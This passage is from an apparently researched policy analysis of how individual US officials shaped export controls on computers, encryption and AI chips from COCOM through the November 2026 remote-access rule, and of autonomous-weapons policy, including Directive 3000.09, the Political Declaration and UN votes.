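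American cyber operations became more visible that same month. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3, Trump said the lights in Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, credited Cyber Command among others with supporting the raid. If hackers did cut the power, the operation came closer to breaching the 2015 norm on infrastructure than any Washington had previously acknowledged. American lawyers could still argue that the norm covers only unlawful damage and that the raid was lawful, though many other governments dispute the raid's legality. The American delegation did not need to change the wording of its position when the Global Mechanism opened in March.

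## Export controls on computers, encryption and AI chips

Export controls require companies to get government permission before selling certain goods, software and know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes most of the rules for products with both civilian and military uses, and the State, Defense and Energy departments help review license applications. Because the bureau publishes and dates its regulations, changes to them are much easier to match to the people in office than changes in classified memos or instructions to diplomats.

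The match is still imperfect, because a regulation carries the bureau's name, whoever pushed for it. BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company by private letter. Because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts rules issued under it from the usual public notice and comment, the Commerce Department can change chip policy in days, while a Pentagon directive takes most of a year.

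### Richard Perle and COCOM

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which decided by consensus. Richard Perle, who also devised Reagan's zero option, ran the Pentagon's side of this work from 1981 to 1987. He wanted to keep Western computers, machine tools and chipmaking equipment away from the Soviet military. In 1985 he and his deputy, Stephen Bryen, set up the Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon office with its own staff to review license applications.

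The Commerce Department under Malcolm Baldrige resisted tighter controls because it worried about lost sales. Reagan had appointed both Baldrige and his opponent at the Pentagon, so he had to choose between them, and by 1985 he had let the Pentagon review some sales to non-communist countries too. In January 1982 the COCOM governments held their first high-level meeting in more than twenty years. In 1984 they agreed to tighten limits on powerful computers, software and telephone switches, and to remove controls on the simplest personal computers.

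Controls had been tightening before Perle took office. In 1974 Senator Jackson, then his employer, had won the Pentagon a formal say over exports to communist countries. Jimmy Carter had stopped many high-technology sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In July 1981 the French president, François Mitterrand, told Reagan that a KGB officer was giving France documents on the Soviet program to acquire Western technology. That news would have alarmed any administration. Another official in Perle's post would probably also have pushed for tighter controls, since the Pentagon benefits from them and exporters take their complaints to Commerce. Perle's own contribution was to give the Pentagon an office that could win disputes over individual export licenses.

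Perle left the Pentagon in 1987, the year Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviets equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded with sanctions, but a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that year that export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. After the Warsaw Pact collapsed, the COCOM governments sharply cut their lists of controlled goods. They dissolved the committee in March 1994, but the Pentagon office still reviews export licenses.

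### Faster computers and higher thresholds

In the 1990s the US government measured computer performance in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a license to export computers above a threshold that depended on the buyer's country. Bill Clinton had courted computer executives in his 1992 campaign. In September 1993 he wrote to Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, promising to loosen the rules, and his administration announced that it would raise the definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. From January 1996 companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China, Russia and about fifty other countries without an individual license. The limit for military buyers in those countries was 2,000.

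Defense Secretary William Perry supported the change. He had long argued that the government should control only what it could keep from an adversary. The Defense and Commerce departments had commissioned a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, who concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be beyond effective control by 1997, because buyers could get them elsewhere or link smaller ones together. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found the evidence for this conclusion thin.

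Silicon Graphics then sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in 1997 Congress took back some of the administration's discretion. It required exporters to notify the government when they sold computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the sensitive countries, and required the president to report to Congress before raising the limits. This slowed the increases only briefly. Clinton raised the limit for these countries to 85,000 in his last days in office, and George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later.

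The limit rose from 7,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, doubling about every 15 months, which was close to the pace at which computers were improving. It kept rising after Perry left, after Congress objected and after the other party took the White House. Technology and industry therefore explain the upward trend far better than any official does. Perry may have mattered in 1995, since a defense secretary who opposed the first large increase could have delayed it.

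### How encryption controls came apart

Until 1996 the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition, and software companies could readily export only weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trial and error as a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed workstations. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine costing under $250,000.

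Clinton's officials had hoped to allow exports of stronger encryption if the government could obtain the keys. In 1996 they moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way to recover keys. Clinton appointed David Aaron as an envoy to win over other governments, but Aaron got little support. By 1999 a majority of the House had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls, and a federal appeals court had ruled that limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case. That September the White House gave way, and rules published in January 2000 let companies export encryption of almost any strength to most buyers after a single technical review.

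Encryption is the clearest case of a policy reversal without a change of personnel. Clinton, Attorney General Janet Reno, FBI director Louis Freeh and William Reinsch, who ran the export bureau, were all in office when the government tightened its demands in 1996 and when it dropped them. Freeh opposed the change throughout. Reinsch had defended the restrictions before Congress and then helped dismantle them. Every administration since has kept the looser rules.

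### Who designed the October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, BIS required a license to sell anyone in China the most powerful AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips, which matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. BIS would deny license applications by default.

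Several officials had worked out the reasoning before they joined the government. In 2020 Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and his colleague Carrick Flynn argued for controls on chipmaking equipment that would keep China dependent on chips from democracies. Khan then joined the technology staff of Joe Biden's NSC, under Tarun Chhabra. Jason Matheny, who had founded the Georgetown center, worked at the White House until shortly before the rule came out. That September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, instead of staying a couple of generations ahead as before. The export bureau under Alan Estevez, with career regulators such as Matthew Borman, turned the plan into regulations.

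They built on steps by three administrations:

- In 2015 Barack Obama's Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying chips to Chinese supercomputing centers.
- In 2019 and 2020 Donald Trump's restricted sales to the telecommunications company Huawei, and extended the limits to chips that foreign factories made for it with American technology.
- In December 2020 it restricted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.
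- In 2021 Biden's added more Chinese supercomputing groups to the Entity List, the register of foreign companies that need a license to buy American technology.

These measures named particular companies, whereas the 2022 rule covered all of China and aimed to hold back its AI, so it amounts to a goal change on Hermann's scale. A second Trump administration in 2021 would probably have added companies to the list, but it is less clear that it would have restricted Nvidia's chip sales to all of China in 2022. The selection problem is severe, however, because Sullivan hired people whose published views already leaned toward such controls. The small group that designed the rule probably decided its form and date, while a decade of growing bipartisan hostility to China did more to make it acceptable.

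Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, quickly designed versions for China that exchanged data just slowly enough to escape the controls. An October 2023 update dropped the data-speed test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) noted that the update kept the China-wide requirement. The update also introduced total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit was 4,800, and lower for chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368.

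### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

A week before leaving office, Biden's officials extended export licensing to the whole world. Under the January 2025 AI diffusion rule, 18 close allies could buy freely, most other countries had a national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, got almost nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the rule also covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of the most powerful closed AI models. The rule made exceptions for small orders and let trusted companies get one authorization to build data centers in many countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

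Biden's team apparently tried to protect the rule from the change of administration. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) cites news reports that Biden's officials had consulted the incoming Trump team. But on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS began to rescind the rule, told its enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

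David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was the rule's best-known opponent inside the White House. He argued that the United States would win the AI race by getting the most countries to build on American chips, and that the caps would push customers toward Huawei. He was with Trump in Saudi Arabia on the day the administration withdrew the rule, and large chip deals with the Gulf states followed that week.

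Sacks supplied the argument against the rule, but it would probably have been withdrawn even without him. Nvidia and Oracle had attacked it in public, countries whose chip imports it capped, such as Poland and India, resented it, and prominent Republicans in Congress wanted it gone. The outgoing president had issued it and it had not yet taken effect, so no company had organized its business around it. The promised replacement took 18 months, which suggests that Sacks and his colleagues agreed more on their objections to the rule than on what should replace it.

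### Blocking and releasing the H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration went further than Biden's had and stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It told the company by letter on April 9 that these exports needed a license, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. NPR reported the same day that the White House had dropped the plan after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, so Huang may have delayed the restriction but did not prevent it. On April 3 Trump had dismissed several NSC staff, including David Feith, who ran the council's technology policy and favored strict controls, so the block did not depend on Feith staying in his post.

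On July 14, four days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses after all. Officials gave different reasons within a day or two of each other. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the decision to an agreement over rare-earth magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 a negotiating chip in the trade talks. Sacks said sales would keep Huawei from taking over the Chinese market.

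Of these explanations, the magnet shortage fits the dates best. China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare-earth metals and related magnets on April 4, and shortages had halted some Western car production by June, when the two governments met in London. Other advisers might have made the same trade, since the H20 was one of the few concessions Beijing had asked for that Trump could grant without Congress. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That idea was most likely his own, since no adviser is known to have campaigned for it beforehand and it resembles other deals he has struck with companies.

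### The opening to the H200

Before Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea on October 30, 2025, Huang sought permission to sell a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line of chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Rubio, Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, all advised against it, and Trump did not offer it. On December 8 he allowed sales of the H200 in return for a 25 percent payment. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, but its TPP is more than six times that of the H20.

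The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters still need a license and must certify that American customers will not have to wait, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what they have shipped to customers in the United States, and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample. Routing the chips through American territory let the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

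Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, credit Huang with largely convincing Trump and Lutnick that sales of less powerful chips help American security, because Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia will not pay for domestic alternatives and will stay dependent on the United States. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, instead credits Sacks with steering policy to benefit industry. The two men made nearly the same case, so we cannot tell from the outcome which of them persuaded Trump. Trump was also easy to persuade, because the plan promised revenue, he likes deals, and he wanted to keep a recent truce with Xi.

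The advisers who opposed selling Blackwell chips to China in October can take some credit for the outcome. They did not preserve the existing policy, but Trump settled on a chip more powerful than the H20 and less powerful than the one Huang wanted. Congress came close to limiting him. The Senate had voted for a provision giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but negotiators left it out of the annual defense bill that December, after Nvidia lobbied against it and Sacks opposed it.

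### Chinese-owned buyers abroad

Chinese companies that could not get the best chips at home turned to data centers in Southeast Asia. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply such chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer was located. The diffusion rule moved this requirement into its worldwide licensing section for the most powerful chips. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

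On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the license requirement still applied. China's commerce ministry protested, but lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction. However, Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) points out that, because the requirement moved to a different section, an exporter can now break the rule without knowing who owns the buyer. The bureau let data centers that already had the restricted chips keep using them.

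Under this requirement and the January rule, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. This mismatch seems to come from two layers of policy, one from Biden's officials in 2023 and one from Trump's deal with Nvidia, rather than from one person's design.

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 to co-chair a council of outside science advisers. The guidance came two months later, but it kept an existing position, so it is weak evidence that his departure changed anything. When a senator asked about Chinese-owned buyers at a July hearing, Abby Warren, Trump's nominee to oversee export rules at BIS, said she was "not aware of any such loophole", according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

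### Lutnick, Bessent and the November 2026 rule

The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centers owned by other companies. Officials worried especially about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that was one of Nvidia's larger customers. BIS began investigating in 2024 whether chips sold to Megaspeed were going to China, which Megaspeed denies. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act since the fall of 2025. When deputies raised the case, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered, "That's a decision for the secretary."

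In a later story based on six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of chips in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick held it up each time. At a meeting on November 5, Bessent, Rubio, Greer and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, argued for the controls. Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war. Trump called Elon Musk for his opinion, then told the group to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to develop some options. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

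The scandal became public that weekend. Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom American intelligence officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The two are not related, and he disputes the suspicion. He resigned on November 12. The next day Bessent said on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months (Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). He added that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg's *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026).

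Under the bureau's regulations, an interagency committee chaired by Commerce controls the Entity List, and a majority of its members can add a company. But a listing takes effect only when Commerce publishes it. According to Curi and Caputo, the department had not added a company in more than a year.

On November 15 BIS announced a new chip rule in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC, a remarkable thing for an agency to write about its own regulation. The rule took effect on November 19 and made four main changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

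- Exporters need a license to supply any data center that gives significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to roughly 760 H200s.
- License requirements return for several dozen countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, that had needed licenses before the diffusion rule. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts most sales to American-owned buyers there.
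- Factories have fewer ways to show that a chip made for an unapproved designer is not an AI chip. This tightens a rule that Biden's officials issued in the same week as the diffusion rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- Most of the diffusion rule is formally gone, including the control on model weights.

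Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule, but the law still required the commerce secretary's authority. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Lutnick had determined that the five added countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. On November 23, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, Commerce also put Megaspeed and six other entities on the Entity List (ChinaTechNews.com, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

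#### How much the secretaries mattered

This is the best recent example of an appointee holding up a decision that the president had reportedly made. It fits Krasner's concession that a president can lose control after he decides. Such delays seldom leave a record, but Lutnick's rivals described this one to reporters while it was happening. If their account is right, he delayed the controls by about six months, from May to November.

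The main reason for doubt is Trump's own position. One of the officials told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had earlier changed the president's mind in a private meeting. If so, Lutnick was carrying out Trump's latest wish. On November 16, the day after the rule's announcement, Trump defended the delay, saying of the two secretaries that "one wants to have a blow-up with China" and that he understood both sides, according to a CNN report relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). In December the White House told Mollman that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick (*Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, 2026). Trump probably would not have responded this way if he felt Lutnick had defied him three times. Lutnick probably had influence because Trump was undecided and a delay suited him.

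Kessler's role is harder to judge. The *New York Times* reported that he abruptly stopped the Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia intervened. A Commerce official told Mollman that Kessler had instructed investigators to proceed "strictly by the book", and Nvidia's top lawyer testified that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. In CBS News's *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick, which suggests that Kessler, as the bureau's head, had less freedom to make his own decisions than Estevez had.

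Bessent's success counts against the idea that officials' positions follow from their posts. Commerce took the exporters' side, as it had under Baldrige, but a treasury secretary who had negotiated the 2025 truces with Beijing would normally warn of a trade war. He and Lutnick had also been rivals since both wanted to run the Treasury, and Lutnick's scandal may have given him a chance to settle their dispute. Rubio, Greer and Hegseth agreed with Bessent, however, so the rule would probably have had enough support without him. His contribution seems to have been a department willing to write the rule when Commerce would not.

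### One president and several policies

Trump, Lutnick, Bessent, Greer, Rubio, Hegseth and Kessler all held office from early 2025 through the changes that followed. Over those 20 months the government blocked the H20, released it, opened sales of the H200 and then tightened the rules on data centers abroad. New appointments and Trump's fixed preferences therefore explain almost none of these shifts. The explanation has to be something that varied, such as who had access to Trump that month or outside events.

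| Explanation | What it fits | What it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| China's control of rare earths and magnets | The H20 release after the London talks; the lack of Entity List additions after the October 2025 truce | The H200 opening, since Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the chip |
| Summit diplomacy | Commerce's inaction on Megaspeed before Trump's trip to China in May 2026 | The November rule, which came out in the week of another trip to China |
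| Industry pressure | The end of the diffusion rule; the H20 release; the H200 opening | The April 2025 block and the November 2026 rule |
| Scandal | The dates of the November rule and the Megaspeed listing | Every earlier decision |

The scandal explains less about the November rule than the dates suggest. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the Huang affair, but officials could hardly have written its 132 pages in the week after his admission. The law firm Wiley described it as "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and the House had voted in January to extend export controls to remote access. As with Stassen's inspected test halt, officials had an option ready when events forced a decision. The midterm elections on November 3 also mattered, since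 Democrats won both chambers and could expect to investigate from January.

Huang's record shows both the influence and the limits of an outsider with access to the president. He met Trump shortly before the July and December 2025 decisions in Nvidia's favor, but executives ask for meetings when a decision is close, so the timing alone is weak evidence that he affected the decisions. He failed to prevent the April 2025 block or get permission to sell Blackwell. His access depended on Trump's goodwill. He kept that goodwill even after resigning, when Trump said he would not mind seeing him back at Nvidia, but it did not stop the November rule.

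Congress made more use of threats than legislation. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked both Huang and Lutnick to testify (Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*, 2026). Lutnick is due to appear on December 17. Mollman reports that some lawmakers want to take export controls away from him, and Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to oversee Commerce's budget in the Senate, has said he is prepared to withhold the department's funding. In 1997 Congress limited Clinton's discretion over computers after a similar embarrassment, but the increases soon resumed.

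Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in Biden's NSC and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the November rule "the first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes" in 18 months. As a designer of the earlier controls he is not a neutral judge, and the rule's effect will depend on a department that did not want it. Much of what he and his colleagues built has nevertheless survived both administrations:

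- Exporters have needed a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump changed how officials review some applications and kept the requirement.
- Blackwell and other chips above the January 2026 limits still face a presumption of denial.
- The 2022 restrictions on chipmaking equipment remain in force.
- Chinese-owned buyers abroad have needed licenses since November 2023, despite a year of confusion.
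- American rules still reach chips that foreign factories make with American technology, a method that Trump's first administration used against Huawei.

The worldwide caps and the control on model weights did not last. Both were introduced in January 2025 and had no precedent under earlier presidents, and the officials who sponsored them left office within a week. By the time the administration changed, the surviving controls had been in force for more than a year, and Congress, the Pentagon and allied governments such as Japan and the Netherlands had adjusted their own policies to them.

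## Autonomous weapons and military AI, 2012 to 2026

The United States had several policies on AI chips in 20 months under one president and nearly the same cabinet. By contrast, a single Pentagon directive has governed autonomous weapons under Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and under seven confirmed defense secretaries. American votes at the UN changed abruptly in 2025, however, so the parts of the position that changed can be compared with those that did not.

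### The Pentagon directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, regulates but does not ban weapons that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and every weapon needs realistic testing and a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three of the Defense Department's most senior officials, once before development and again before troops receive them.

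Weapons that do not need the senior reviews include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen, and supervised defensive systems that shoot down missiles heading for a base or a crewed ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger in the Pentagon's policy office, led the working group that drafted it. Conditions should have favored individual influence, since no service had a large program to protect and the president had no public view on autonomous weapons. The United States also adopted the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as its formula abroad. Campaigners and many other governments prefer "meaningful human control", which suggests supervision during an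 attack, whereas a commander can exercise judgment when deciding to launch.

Other drafters would probably have produced much the same policy. The Navy had used automated guns against incoming missiles since about 1980, and the directive's exemptions covered weapons of that kind. The services would have objected during clearance to a draft that banned them. Scharre's group had more freedom over the wording and over whether to require senior reviews, since no existing practice did.

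Trump's first administration made only minor changes, in 2017. Biden's deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed a new version on January 25, 2023. The office in charge of the rewrite was the Pentagon's new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office under Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had co-written the study of former rebels and nuclear weapons. The main changes were:

- The reviewers' titles now match a reorganized Pentagon.
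- A standing working group helps weapons developers through the senior reviews, and a flowchart shows which weapons need them.
- Developers must follow the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under Trump.
- Supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment, as opposed to people, no longer need senior review.
- The definition of an autonomous weapon refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator".

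The revision of the directive counts as an adjustment on Hermann's scale. Horowitz had written about autonomous weapons with Scharre years earlier, so the department knew his views when it hired him. Pentagon rules already called for renewing the directive, which was ten years old. Horowitz probably made the reviews easier to use, but the revision left the sentence on human judgment unchanged and still banned nothing.

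#### Under Pete Hegseth

Hegseth has talked about autonomy very differently from his predecessors. In July 2025 he canceled rules that had slowed drone purchases, and in January 2026 he told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. That led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A department spokesman said the Pentagon did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. OpenAI then signed an agreement with the department that cited the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, so Biden's version was still in force a year into Hegseth's tenure.

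Hegseth left the directive alone for that long even though he restored Trump's old landmine rule within his first year. The most likely reason is that the directive did not get in his way. Obama's landmine rule banned the use of a weapon, while the directive only requires officials to review one, with a waiver for emergencies. As with the cyber norms, an official has little reason to attack a policy that already allows what he wants. The directive's survival is therefore weak evidence that career officials or procedure held Hegseth back.

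Congress has made it harder to repeal the directive quietly. A December 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to it, and a law passed a year later requires regular reports on approvals and waivers. Neither law gives Congress a veto, and Hegseth could still replace the directive with a memorandum.

### The Political Declaration

Three weeks after Hicks signed the new directive, Bonnie Jenkins, Biden's under secretary of state for arms control, announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration is a non-binding list of practices that governments can endorse, such as legal reviews, testing, training for users, senior oversight of important uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of it restates Pentagon policy.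 The State Department's arms control bureau, under Mallory Stewart, handled the diplomacy, and Horowitz's office worked on the military side.

The United States preferred voluntary rules before this group began its project. In December 2021, the year before Horowitz joined the Pentagon, American diplomats in Geneva rejected a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Horowitz, Jenkins and Stewart can claim more credit for extending the declaration to all military AI, not only weapons, and for winning it support. Officials from the endorsing governments first met in Maryland in March 2024, and nearly 60 governments had endorsed the declaration by the time Biden left office.

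When U.S. officials revised the February 2023 text that November, they also gave up its call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden's 2022 nuclear review had already committed the United States to such control, so the change affected what Washington asked of others.

The United States seems to have stopped promoting the declaration without renouncing it. In November 2025 the American delegation explained its UN vote by praising Pentagon policy and welcoming talks elsewhere, but it did not mention the declaration, which would have been an obvious example of both. The United States had endorsed the closing documents of the first two summits in the series that began in The Hague, but it declined to endorse that of the third, held in Spain in February 2026. By then the State Department had merged the bureau that ran the declaration into a larger one. The declaration has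 no secretariat or treaty text, so the United States can let it lapse by no longer calling meetings. This fits Drezner's finding that officials in the first Trump administration were better at weakening institutions than at building them.

### How the United States voted at the UN

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023 and on military AI since 2024. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The figures show votes in favor, against and abstaining, and a dash marks an unconfirmed result.

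| Year | Autonomous weapons, committee | Autonomous weapons, full Assembly | US vote | Military AI, committee | Military AI, full Assembly | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | Yes | No resolution | No resolution | |
| 2024 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | Yes | 165-2-6 | 159-2-5 | Yes |
| 2025 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | No | 163-5-5 | 167-5-5 | No |
| 2026 | 163 in favor | — | — | — | — | — |

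The state-by-state record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) confirms that the United States voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States as opposing both resolutions in 2025. The 2026 figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Klare gave the 2025 committee vote on military AI as 166 in favor, but the chair announced 163, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

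In that transcript, the American delegation explained its vote on the military AI resolution. It argued that letting the UN decide how AI develops would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and would hold back innovation. It called the United States "the gold standard" for using AI in every field, including the military, and rejected the resolution's references to human rights law.

The objection to human rights law cannot explain the vote by itself, because the United States could have voted as India did. India told the same meeting that it did not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict, abstained on the two paragraphs that mentioned them, and voted for the resolution as a whole.

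The resolution had changed little since the United States voted for it in 2024. The Dutch delegate said the main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. UN staff estimated the extra cost at $77,600, far too little to explain a vote against the resolution. The United States objected instead to the resolution's direction, saying the text risked starting down a path toward global control.

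The autonomous weapons resolution is a less exact comparison because its sponsors rewrote it. The 2024 version arranged consultations in New York, while the 2025 version asked the countries already negotiating in Geneva to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiations". The United States has long opposed negotiating a treaty, so a Democratic administration might also have disliked the new wording. But it would probably have abstained or explained its doubts, since American diplomats had voted yes in 2024 on a text that noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty.

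#### Countries whose leaders did not change

Other governments help to show whether the American change was part of a wider trend. In December 2024 three states voted against the autonomous weapons resolution and 15 abstained. A year later, all 18 except Lithuania, Romania and Syria had the same national leader.

- Nine of the 15 voted the same way again. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, and China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained.
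- Five moved toward the resolution. India voted yes, and Estonia, Fiji, Latvia and Ukraine no longer abstained.
- Israel moved from abstaining to voting no.

Burundi and Argentina, which had voted yes in 2024, also stopped supporting the text, though their leaders had not changed. Burundi voted no and Argentina abstained. But there was no general drift toward opposition, and the states that had doubted the text moved slightly toward supporting it. Canada, Germany and Japan all changed heads of government between the two votes, and none of them opposed the resolution or abstained. The American reversal must therefore have had causes in Washington.

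Russia's position is the steadiest. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) notes that Russia had also voted no the year before. In 2025 its delegate, quoted in a second session record from UN Transcripts, said autonomous weapons could be more effective than human-operated weapons and could reduce errors.

India, by contrast, voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025, all under Narendra Modi and the same foreign minister. India (2025) credited the sponsors with trying to accommodate its concerns and repeated that Geneva was the right place for the talks. A country can therefore change its vote because the text changed, which is a reason to be careful about crediting any official with a single changed vote.

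Israel and Argentina had close ties to Trump, and their votes, like Burundi's, may have followed Washington's. If so, the American change affected other countries' votes as well as its own, although 164 states still approved the resolution.

#### AI in nuclear command

In 2025 the United States also voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. An American delegation under Biden might well have voted no too, even though his administration had made much the same commitment. Britain and France had also made it, and both voted no. Nuclear powers generally resist having the General Assembly instruct them about their arsenals. The resolution had no earlier version, so there is no previous American vote for comparison.

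### Geneva before and after 2025

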